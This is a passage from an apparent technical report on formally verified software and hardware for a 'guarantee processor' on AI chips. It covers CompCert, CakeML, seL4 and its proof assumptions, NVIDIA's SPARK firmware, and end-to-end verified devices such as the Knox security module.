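CertFC's proof extends only as far as its C source code, so a bug in the compiler that turns this code into machine code could undo the guarantee. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of such a bug, using a five-line program that stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another, then returns whether the first is greater. When compiled with the version of GCC, a widely used compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, the program wrongly returned true. A policy engine compiled with the same bug could accept firmware version 1 under a rule that requires a version above 255.

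CompCert, the compiler that the proofs of Jitk and CertFC rely on, closes most of this gap. Its developers wrote its main parts in Rocq and proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source specifies.

### What the theorem promises

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as its inputs and outputs along the way, together with how the run turns out: it finishes, continues forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it performs an operation to which C gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Write $P \Downarrow B$ if program $P$ can run with behaviour $B$, and call $P$ safe if it can never go wrong. If CompCert compiles the C program $P$ to the assembly program $Q$, then

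$$P \text{ safe} \ \Rightarrow\ \forall B:\ \big(Q \Downarrow B \ \Rightarrow\ P \Downarrow B\big).$$

The compiled program does only what the source allows. Where C leaves a choice open, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments, the compiler picks one of the allowed options. A requirement that holds for every behaviour of the source therefore also holds for the assembly code. For example, if a proof shows that the C version of an engine always denies a certain job, the assembly version also denies it.

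CompCert's theorem does not cover a source program that can execute undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and they describe how one of them disabled a security check in Native Client, Google's software for confining untrusted code. A routine rewrite left the code shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C does not define, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing. CompCert's theorem would not have ruled this out, so whoever proves a policy engine correct has to show separately that its source is free of undefined behaviour.

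### One pass on two lines of code

In 2009 CompCert translated programs in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Leroy's team defined each language precisely and proved each pass correct separately. The proofs combine easily. If the first pass's output does only what the source allows, and the second pass's output does only what the first pass's output allows, then the second pass's output does only what the source allows.

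Register allocation is a good pass to follow. Programs use as many variables as they like, but a processor has only a few registers, so variables have to share them. Suppose an engine adds a new job's operations to the total used so far and compares the sum with a limit. The original code is on the left and the compiled version on the right:

```
total = used + ops         r1 = r1 + r2
ok    = total <= limit     r1 = r1 <= r3
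```

The compiler has put `used` in register r1, `ops` in r2 and `limit` in r3, and it reuses r1 for `total` and then for `ok`. If `used` is 60, `ops` is 50 and `limit` is 100, r1 holds 110 after the first line, while the variable `used` is still 60 in the original program. This mismatch is harmless because no later line reads `used`.

The proof therefore requires agreement only on variables that the program will still read. Let $R(v)$ be the value of variable $v$ in the original program, $\varphi(v)$ the register that the compiler chose for it, and $R'$ the contents of the registers. The two programs match at a given point if

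$$R(v) = R'(\varphi(v)) \quad \text{for every variable } v \text{ still needed at that point.}$$

After the first line, the program will still use `total` and `limit`, and r1 and r3 hold the right values, 110 and 100. After the second line, it will use only `ok`, which is false in both versions. The rest of the argument, called a simulation proof, works as it did for Jitterbug. Every step preserves the match, so complete runs agree. CompCert's developers carried out this argument in Rocq for passes that rearrange whole functions.

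If the compiler had put `total` in r3, the first line would have overwritten the limit with 110. The second would then have compared 110 with 110 and approved a job that exceeds the limit. In CompCert, unproved code chooses the registers, and a small program that the team proved correct then checks that no two variables needed at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

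The whole development came to 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. The proofs made up 76 percent of the lines and the compiler itself 14 percent.

### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing of compilers. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it ends. Testers compile the same program with three or more compilers, and if the checksums differ, a majority vote usually shows which compiler is wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct answer, because they must avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in C and must not depend on any of the 52 choices that C leaves to the compiler.

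Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In a separate experiment, they compiled a million random programs with old and new versions of GCC and LLVM, which took 20 machines about a week and a half. Switching off optimisation, a common precaution in safety-critical work, would not have avoided every bug, since 23 of those in GCC and LLVM appeared even with it off.

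The team spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found bugs. In one, CompCert 1.6 miscompiled a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The compiled code returned no instead of yes because it did not treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which turns C text into the language where the proof began. Two more came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction with the number −44,432, too large for its 16-bit field, and the assembler rejected it. CompCert's developers responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

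Csmith found no errors in CompCert's optimisation passes, though it had found errors in those of all the other compilers tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any errors that produced wrong code. The evidence is strongest for the optimisation passes, which Csmith was designed to test. It is weaker for the front end, and there is none for floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, which Csmith did not yet generate.

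Csmith later found milder faults in CompCert. According to a reader's comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Csmith co-author Regehr, 64-bit integers added many new cases to CompCert 2.0 and 2.1, and the compiler stopped with an internal error on some that its developers had missed. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

### The parts outside the theorem

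*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) looks for places in CompCert and two of its variants where an error could still produce wrong code.

| Part | What it does | Faults they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's extraction tool and the OCaml compiler | Turn the proved definitions into a compiler that runs | None known to cause wrong code |
| Preprocessing and parts of parsing | Turn C text into a typed syntax tree | An array of 3 bytes where C requires 4 |
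| Expansion of compound instructions | Replaces operations such as "copy this block" with processor instructions | Silent wrong code for memory copies on four kinds of processor |
| Assembly printing | Writes each instruction as text | Operands in the wrong order; in one variant, "nand" printed as "and" |
| Assembler and linker | Turn the text into one executable file | None described |
| Model of the processor and its calling conventions | States what each instruction does and how functions pass values | Wrong lists of the registers that some instructions overwrite |

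They found no bugs in the proved parts. Most of the bugs they did find were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions, and ordinary systematic testing could have caught them. Researchers have put much of their effort into removing the need to trust extraction, although extraction had caused no known cases of wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé would rather see the descriptions of processors tested against real processors.

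The wrong register lists seem to have done no harm, because CompCert happened not to keep long-lived values in the affected registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty lists, and still released a compiler that produced wrong code.

CompCert also assumes that memory never runs out, which is unrealistic for a small processor inside a chip enclosure. The theorem does not cover calls between code compiled by CompCert and code compiled by another compiler, so an engine linked to a library built with a different compiler would depend on both compilers following the same conventions.

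The proof has since been extended to some of these parts. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe work at Framatome, which uses CompCert for software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Much of that software copies signals from one block of memory to another. In a variant called Chamois-CompCert, they replaced most of the unproved code for memory copies with a proved version that also merges neighbouring copies. The functions that read input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added the change to its regular toolchain.

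### CakeML and translation validation

CakeML, a functional programming language related to OCaml, avoids several of CompCert's unproved steps. Its compiler produces machine code without a separate assembler. According to *SafeJIT*, the proofs also cover the runtime and the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. CakeML's developers have run the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant HOL4, producing a machine-code compiler that the theorem covers. Users therefore need not trust an extraction tool or another compiler to build it. *Misquoted No More* (2026) lists six kinds of processor that the compiler can target, including Arm and RISC-V.

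The descriptions of those processors still have to be right. Monniaux and Boulmé note that CakeML once had the same kind of bug on MIPS that CompCert had on PowerPC, where a number was too large for its field. CakeML's garbage collector may also be a drawback on a small device. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes Pancake, a simpler language for low-level code whose compiler reuses the later stages of CakeML's. The compiler's correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code performs exactly the same input and output as the source, provided the stack has enough space.

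Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks each of its outputs. A separate program, the validator, compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the pair only if it can establish that they match. If someone has proved that

$$\text{validate}(P, Q) = \text{true} \ \Rightarrow\ Q \text{ does only what } P \text{ allows},$$

then an accepted output is as trustworthy as one from a proved compiler. CompCert's register check works this way on a small scale. No validator can recognise every correct translation, so it will sometimes reject good code. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of its C code, validated GCC's output instead of using CompCert, partly because the two projects might have understood C differently.

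Framatome uses both methods. Engineers draw a reactor's control logic as a diagram, and a generator turns it into C. A checker that shares no code with the generator confirms that the C has the same blocks and connections as the diagram, in an order that follows the flow of signals. CompCert compiles the C only after it passes this check.

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) measures how much more work it takes to write an optimisation with a full proof than with a certificate that a proved checker examines on each run. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the same three optimisations both ways. The full proofs took 8 to 20 times as much of the agent's working time, or about four times as much when Rinard included the work of extending the checker. The agent also chose slower algorithms for the fully proved versions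 because they were easier to reason about.

Both versions belong to Axon, a compiler for a small Fortran-like language that Claude Code wrote and proved in Lean in 34 days. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports a bug that a test exposed and the proof could easily have missed. Axon was storing values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves. The formal model covered the processor but not the operating system, so it had no rule against this.

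Translation validation has a practical advantage for a guarantee processor because the chip's makers need assurance about only one engine, which they compile perhaps four times a year, whereas a compiler proof covers every program anyone might compile. Each government could run the validator on that one file. If the validator rejected correct code, the engineers could adjust the source and try again, with some delay.

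### CompCert in 2026

According to its website, CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that CompCert was approved for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. For the first time, an avionics manufacturer can count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification. Proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests that the rules would otherwise require on the compiled code. AbsInt also sells Valex, which checks the finished executable against CompCert's internal version of the assembly code to catch errors made by the assembler or linker.

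On Leroy's small set of benchmarks from 2009, CompCert's code ran 12 percent slower than GCC's at optimisation level 2 and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Berard and Kreckel say that CompCert still lacks some optimisations that other compilers have.

The theorem does not cover how long a program takes, and timing can reveal secrets. If a program compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, an attacker can infer from the running time how many characters were right. A guarantee processor that signs messages with a secret key would face the same danger. Programmers avoid it by writing code whose running time does not depend on the secret, but *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that mainstream compilers often undo this by adding branches. Researchers have proved that a slightly modified CompCert preserves this property.

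*FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) goes further by modifying CompCert to remove branches that depend on secrets. The compiled program computes both alternatives and then selects the right result. The team tested it on an electronic door opener that decrypts messages on a RISC-V processor. In a simple timing model, decryption took between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles before the change and always took 200,100 after it. With a data cache in the model, the time still varied between 452,000 and 556,000 cycles, because the program looked up table values at positions that depended on the key. The team had to rewrite those lookups in the source code. Only part of the compiler transformation has a proof.

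## seL4: a proved kernel and its stated assumptions

Besides the policy engine, a guarantee processor would need to run code that receives rule updates, reads the accelerator's counters and signs messages. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the network code and changes the 7 in the stored firmware rule to a 0. A fully proved engine will then let jobs run on any firmware, because it correctly applies whatever rule is in memory. The engine's proof is of little use unless something keeps other programs out of its memory.

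The operating-system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and controls which memory every other program can reach, so one fault in it can undo every protection built on top. Mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates from typical bug rates that they contain thousands of faults. A microkernel is far smaller because device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4, a microkernel, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel.

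### Capabilities

A program on seL4 cannot touch an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, unless it holds a capability for it. A capability names one object and what its holder may do with it. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so programs cannot forge them. The designers of a guarantee processor might divide the software like this:

| Program | Capabilities |
|---|---|
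| Network code | Use the network device; send messages to the engine |
| Counter driver | Read the accelerator's counters; send messages to the engine |
| Policy engine | Use its own memory; receive messages; start a job |

An attacker who takes over the network code can send the engine a false rule update, which the engine should reject because it has no valid signature. The attacker cannot overwrite the stored rule or start a job, since the network code holds no capability for either.

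Capabilities also prevent the confused deputy attack. Suppose a user asks a logging service to write a log and gives it the name of the file that holds the rules. A system based on access lists allows the write because the logging service has permission to write to that file. In a capability system, the user must supply a capability for the destination, so the request fails because the user has none for the rules file.

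When seL4 starts, it keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives capabilities for the rest to the first program, which shares them out. A program that wants a new kernel object, such as a thread, must supply the memory from its own share. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and one program cannot use up another's share. But the first program belongs in the trusted computing base, since a bug in it could give the network code access to the engine's memory.

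### From abstract specification to C

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in how much detail they fix, as the scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows:

- The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
- The executable specification searches queues from the highest priority to the lowest and picks the first thread that is ready.
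- The C code does the same search using linked lists and pointers.

The team wrote a prototype in Haskell and translated it automatically into the executable specification. They then wrote the C code by hand, because the software needed to run Haskell programs is much larger than seL4 and would have been hard to verify.

The proof that one level correctly implements the level above is a simulation argument, like those for Jitterbug and CompCert. It shows that every step of the lower level matches a step that the upper level allows. Chaining these proofs shows that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can reach, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. If the assumptions hold, the theorem therefore implies that the kernel never crashes and every call to it finishes.

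Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must remain true after every kernel operation. The team proved more than 150. Some of them justify a shortcut for reusing memory. Before the kernel reuses a region, it must confirm that nothing still refers to an object there, and searching all of memory would be slow. seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability was derived from which. According to the invariants, every object in use has a capability that descends from the one covering the object's memory region. If the region's capability has no descendants, nothing in the region is in use, and the kernel can check for descendants by comparing pointers.

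The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an x86 port had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already removed those while proving the executable specification. That stage led to some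 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs.

### Security theorems and the binary

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The seL4 team therefore proved separately that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, and the results carry over to the C code.

Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. In simplified form, if program $p$ runs, or the kernel acts on its behalf, and memory goes from $s$ to $s'$, then for every address $a$,

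$$s'(a) \neq s(a) \ \Rightarrow\ a \in \text{writable}(p).$$

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* explains that this limits what a component can do, even one as large and unverified as Linux. The designers of a guarantee processor could run a complicated network program without verifying it, provided they verified how the capabilities were distributed.

Confidentiality concerns reading. Imagine two runs that start out the same except for data that $p$ may not read. If $s \sim_p t$ means that $p$ cannot tell states $s$ and $t$ apart, the requirement is roughly

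$$s \sim_p t \ \Rightarrow\ s' \sim_p t'$$

after each run has taken the same step. Whatever $p$ can observe is then independent of the hidden data.

The team closed the remaining gap, between C and machine code, by translation validation of GCC's output. According to microkerneldude (2013), Heiser's blog, they started from a formal model of Arm processors that Cambridge researchers had built and extensively tested. They used this model to turn the kernel's binary into a logical expression in the proof assistant HOL4, and then into functions closer to the C source. Automatic tools, including the SMT solver Z3, check that these functions match the verified C code, and if the check succeeds, nobody has to trust the compiler or linker.

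### What the proofs assume

The table lists the assumptions the seL4 Foundation publishes in *What the Proofs Assume* and the progress made on each.

| Assumption | What could go wrong | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler and linker are correct | The machine code differs from the C code | Removed on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | The kernel mixes up two programs' registers | Still assumed |
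| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | The kernel starts in a state the proof does not cover | Still assumed, though the team proved an earlier version's design |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | A program keeps access to memory it has lost | Still assumed |
| The kernel's own memory behaves uniformly | A kernel write lands in the wrong place | The team proved conditions it believes are sufficient, but the proof assistant cannot tell whether one is missing |
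| Devices do not overwrite memory | A device changes the kernel or the engine | Still assumed |
| Hardware behaves as modelled | A faulty circuit or a tamperer changes a value | Still assumed |

The assumption about devices matters most for an AI chip. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor. An accelerator or network card that can reach the engine's memory could change a rule without the kernel detecting it. Many systems have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes it into account. A chip designer could avoid the problem by giving the guarantee processor separate memory with no path from the accelerator.

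These assumptions have failed in practice. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described a critical fault in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm, including verified ones. A program could crash the kernel by asking it to clean cached data for a page that was no longer mapped, though only programs with unusually broad control over their memory could do this. The theorem that the kernel never crashes remains valid because it assumes that cache operations are harmless. The release also fixed code for switching between programs, which the proof likewise assumes is correct. On some Arm systems, that code had let one guest operating system overwrite another's register value.

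For the next release, developers audited the code that the proofs leave out. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. Such audits are practical because the assumptions cover so little code, but they give weaker assurance than a proof. A government relying on seL4 would have to follow these releases, and each replacement kernel would need its own proof check.

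### Time as a leak

The confidentiality theorem covers information that programs pass through memory or kernel data, but not what they can learn from timing. Suppose the engine signs a message using a table, and the secret key determines which entries it reads. Loading those entries pushes some of another program's data out of the cache, a small, fast memory that both share. When the other program runs again, it can time its own reads to work out which data was removed, and so learn something about the key. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the program reads only what its capabilities allow, and the kernel model has no clock or cache.

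Speculative execution creates a similar leak. To save time, many processors guess the result of a test and keep executing instructions based on that guess. If the guess was wrong, they discard that work, but the cache keeps traces of what they read. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks use such traces to recover secrets. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists defences against both on x86 processors, starting with seL4 version 9.0.0. Even a guarantee processor without speculative execution would leak information through any cache its programs share.

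Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms against these leaks. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache. When it switches between groups, it clears any hardware it cannot divide. It also makes every switch take the same time, because the time needed for clearing could reveal what the last program did.

Nobody has finished proving that seL4 enforces time protection. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney, where Heiser's group works, reported in September that a new approach had removed an important obstacle. The earlier approach had broken many of the kernel's existing proofs. The group is also building message channels on a RISC-V system that carry information in only one direction. With an ordinary channel, a sender may learn about the receiver from how quickly it collects messages.

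### Which proofs hold on which processors

A proof for one type of processor does not automatically apply to another, because the kernel contains different code for each. In the table, a dash means the project reports no completed proof.

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
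| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | Yes | – | – | – |

Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the real-time proof for RISC-V in 2026. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* announced a binary proof for RISC-V several years ago, but the project's list of verified configurations shows a binary proof only for one 32-bit Arm board. Anyone building a RISC-V guarantee processor should therefore rerun the binary check on the exact kernel they ship.

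Real-time scheduling lets the kernel limit a program's share of the processor, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10. On a guarantee processor, such a limit would keep an attacker who floods the network code with messages from leaving the engine no time to make decisions. Showing that the engine always meets a deadline also requires a bound on how long the kernel can take. Researchers first calculated this bound for an older Arm processor, but it became outdated after Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser's group has recently redone the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors, whose designs anyone can inspect.

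All these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core. For several cores, the project plans to run a separate copy of seL4 on each, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proofs for this setup for the third quarter of 2028. One core could be enough for a guarantee processor that only decides whether jobs may start.

The kernel also comes without drivers, networking or a file system. LionsOS, an open-source system from UNSW, supplies these as small separate programs, and its developers expect to finish verifying it in 2027. Its Ethernet driver for one chip has 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775, so the LionsOS driver should be much easier to verify. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of the company Galois reported verifying an existing Ethernet driver written in C for a deployed system. The team replaced the calls to seL4 with minimal descriptions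 of what they do, so the result depends on those descriptions being accurate.

A driver proof also needs an accurate description of the device. Manufacturers' datasheets are often incomplete or wrong, so Liam Murphy and others at UNSW derive the description from the device's circuit design. The makers of a guarantee processor could do the same for the counter that supplies `context.ops`, since they would have its circuit design.

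### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seL4 on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. According to DARPA (2025), a team it hired to attack the systems could take them over remotely when the programme began. Engineers then rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

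Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes the new design, which had two computers. One controlled the flight, using C code that specialised tools had generated along with statements to prove about it. The other ran seL4 and handled communication with the ground. One of its two partitions held the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera software on Linux. The attackers put their own code in the Linux partition, so the test was whether they could get any further after breaking into part of the vehicle.

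In the final test, in February 2017, the helicopter flew a routine mission near Mesa, Arizona, with two pilots on board. During the flight, attacks came from the camera software and from a virus introduced by a USB stick during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In 2021 DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack the quadcopter, and Heiser reports that none of them compromised the system.

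This is good evidence that seL4 can contain a hostile program on a working machine, as the integrity theorem predicts. It is weaker evidence about attacks that use permitted channels, since the kernel delivers commands sent over those channels whether or not they are harmful. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that also threatens the HACMS approach. The attackers at Mesa were also limited to software, whereas the owner of an AI chip would have physical access to the hardware, and seL4's proofs assume that nobody has tampered with it.

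## Verified firmware on GPUs and proofs that reach the circuit

seL4's proofs assume that the boot code and the hardware are correct. On an AI chip, the boot code comes from the manufacturer, and NVIDIA has proved some properties of its own. Researchers have gone much further with small devices, for which they have proofs that run from a short specification down to the circuit.

### The small processors inside a GPU

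Besides the units that do AI computations, an NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, which start the chip, check its firmware and manage its resources. *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025), a conference talk by NVIDIA engineers, says the company began moving these processors from its own Falcon design to RISC-V in 2016. By 2024 it had shipped more than a billion RISC-V cores. NVIDIA also wrote a separation kernel for them, which isolates programs on the same processor from each other, much as seL4 does.

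On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and runs code from the boot ROM, which is read-only memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the computer's driver then sends the FSP the location of the next firmware, with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main control program. A mistake in the boot ROM would undermine every later check, and NVIDIA could not correct it on chips already sold.

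### What a SPARK contract adds

NVIDIA's engineers gave the same talk at the Black Hat conference in 2025. According to Security Point Break's blog report, *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray*, they said the boot ROM and the separation kernel were written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Programmers give each procedure a contract, which consists of a precondition the caller must meet beforehand and a postcondition the procedure must meet by the time it finishes.

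Cedar rules cannot keep a running total, so a cap on the computation spent on one model needs a separate program to add up the jobs. Here is a made-up SPARK contract for one:

```
procedure Add_Job (Total : in out Count; Ops : in Count; OK : out Boolean)
with
  Pre  => Total <= Limit,
  Post => OK = (Ops <= Limit - Total'Old) and then
          Total = (if OK then Total'Old + Ops else Total'Old);
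```

A `Count` is a whole number from 0 to $2^{63}-1$, and `Total'Old` is the total before the procedure ran. The postcondition requires the procedure to approve a job exactly when it fits under the limit, and to add only approved jobs to the total.

The procedure can safely start with the test `OK := Ops <= Limit - Total`, because the precondition keeps the result of the subtraction between 0 and the limit. SPARK's tools would reject the more obvious version, `OK := Total + Ops <= Limit`, because the sum can exceed $2^{63}-1$ if `Ops` is huge. In C, such a sum often wraps round to a negative number, which would pass the test.

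Now suppose the programmer leaves out the postcondition and writes a procedure that sets `OK` to true every time. It never overflows or touches the wrong memory, so the tools accept it, even though it approves every job. With the postcondition in place, they reject it. If $B$ is the body of a procedure, the full claim is

$$\forall x:\ \text{Pre}(x) \ \Rightarrow\ B \text{ runs on } x \text{ without error and } \text{Post}(x, B(x)).$$

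A team that proves only the absence of run-time errors gets the first half of the conclusion.

### What NVIDIA has proved

Most published detail on NVIDIA's proofs comes from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools and so has an interest in making them look good. Its case study *NVIDIA* reports that by 2022 NVIDIA had written many components of its GPU firmware in SPARK, along with "portions" of its boot ROMs and some components of an isolation kernel. The engineers mainly wanted to rule out run-time errors, and they proved functional properties only "in some cases". One was an embedded operating system, whose architect, Cameron Buschardt, needed proof that the critical parts of the code matched a model.

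AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) still refers to "selected" modules. NVIDIA may have converted whole boot ROMs since 2022, or the blog report of the Black Hat talk may have simplified. Either way, this partly explains Petrie and Aarne's remark that the security logic on these processors "appears to be formally verified". For most of the SPARK code, the proved property is probably the absence of run-time errors.

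That property does not make a boot ROM secure. The public key arrives with the firmware, so the boot code must also check that the key is NVIDIA's. Code that omitted this step would start anyone's firmware and could still pass every run-time check. Although James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, estimates that about 70 percent of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK, a missing key check still can.

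SPARK code can also call C code. According to Marko Mitic of NVIDIA, the tools prove the precondition of such a call, but engineers have to test the postcondition. If `Add_Job` got its operation count from a C driver, the proof would depend on the driver returning the right number.

Adopting SPARK seems to have taken modest effort. In a trial in late 2018, a small team took three months to convert nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of that trial and more than fifty by mid-2022. Xu had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay minor as long as teams chose small, isolated pieces of code. Buschardt, whose first attempts at harder proofs were "disastrous", later found no loss of speed compared with C. All these figures and judgements come from AdaCore's case study, and they mostly concern ruling out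 run-time errors, which takes far less work than ruling out wrong answers.

Outsiders cannot check any of these proofs, because NVIDIA keeps the firmware closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the mode of NVIDIA's H100 that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. To find out what each security processor does, they had to intercept messages between the driver and the chip and compare them with patents. They still could not settle which processor handles attestation, the signed evidence of what a device is running. An NVIDIA talk attributes it to the Foundation Security Processor, but the patents attribute it to a different one. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy doesn't matter for security, since users of that mode must trust both processors. But a government relying on a proof about the attestation code would need to know which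 processor runs that code, and would want to read the contracts and rerun the proof.

### A lightbulb proved from program to processor

Bugs often arise where two layers of a system meet, because the people who built them understood the interface differently. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, avoid this by proving both layers against the same formal description of the interface. Their device receives network packets and switches a lightbulb on or off. They defined its application, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor in Rocq, so that a single theorem covers all four. In outline, if $H$ is the processor loaded with the compiled program, then for every sequence $\tau$ of inputs and outputs,

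$$\tau \text{ can occur on } H \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the specification allows } \tau.$$

Nobody has to trust the compiler or the description of RISC-V instructions here, because neither appears in the final statement. If the compiler and the processor had handled an instruction differently, the two halves of the proof would not have fitted together.

In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter describe replacing the hardware and the software separately with the versions proved in Rocq and showing that each worked with its mainstream counterpart. The proof does not fix in advance which devices are attached to the processor, so a guarantee processor could use the same structure with an accelerator's counter in place of the lightbulb.

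The theorem does not cover timing. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that the theorem's processor model leaves out how many clock cycles each step takes. This omission hardly matters for a lightbulb but would matter for a device that holds a signing key.

### Knox: leaking no more than the specification

A hardware security module stores a secret and performs a few operations with it, so that someone who takes over the attached computer cannot copy the secret. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework for proving that such a device works correctly and leaks nothing beyond what its specification allows.

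One of their devices stores a secret behind a PIN and stops accepting guesses after ten wrong ones. Its specification has two operations, "store" and "retrieve". A proof that both return the right answers would not rule out a timing leak, such as a PIN check that takes longer when the first digits of a guess are right.

Knox rules this out by comparing two situations. In the first, the attacker is connected to the real device, sets its input wires and reads its output wires at every clock cycle. In the second, a program called an emulator produces the output signals. The emulator never sees the PIN or the secret and can only call "store" and "retrieve", as any user could. If the attacker cannot tell the two apart, the signals on the wires reveal only what the two operations already reveal. Let $D$ be the driver, which describes how an honest computer turns an operation into signals on the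 wires. The device is secure if

$$\exists\, E:\quad \text{real}(\text{device}, D) \approx \text{ideal}(\text{specification}, E),$$

where $E$ is an emulator and $\approx$ means that no sequence of inputs distinguishes the two sides. Athalye and colleagues call this information-preserving refinement. It fails for the device with the revealing delay. The emulator learns from "retrieve" only whether the whole guess was right, so it cannot reproduce a delay that depends on the first digits.

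To build an emulator, the team runs a copy of the circuit on dummy data. When the copy is about to complete an operation, the emulator calls the specification and inserts the answer into the copy's memory. From then on, the copy should behave exactly like the real device.

This proof exposed a flaw that nobody would have found by reading the source code alone. The device added one to its count of bad guesses after a wrong guess and reset the count to zero after a right one. The compiled code took slightly longer to save the increased count than the reset count, so an attacker could send a guess and cut the power after a reset would have been saved but before an increase would. A wrong guess would go uncounted, and the right one would reset the count. By trying every PIN this way, the attacker could clear the count and then make a new batch of ordinary guesses. The team fixed the flaw by making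 both cases take the same time.

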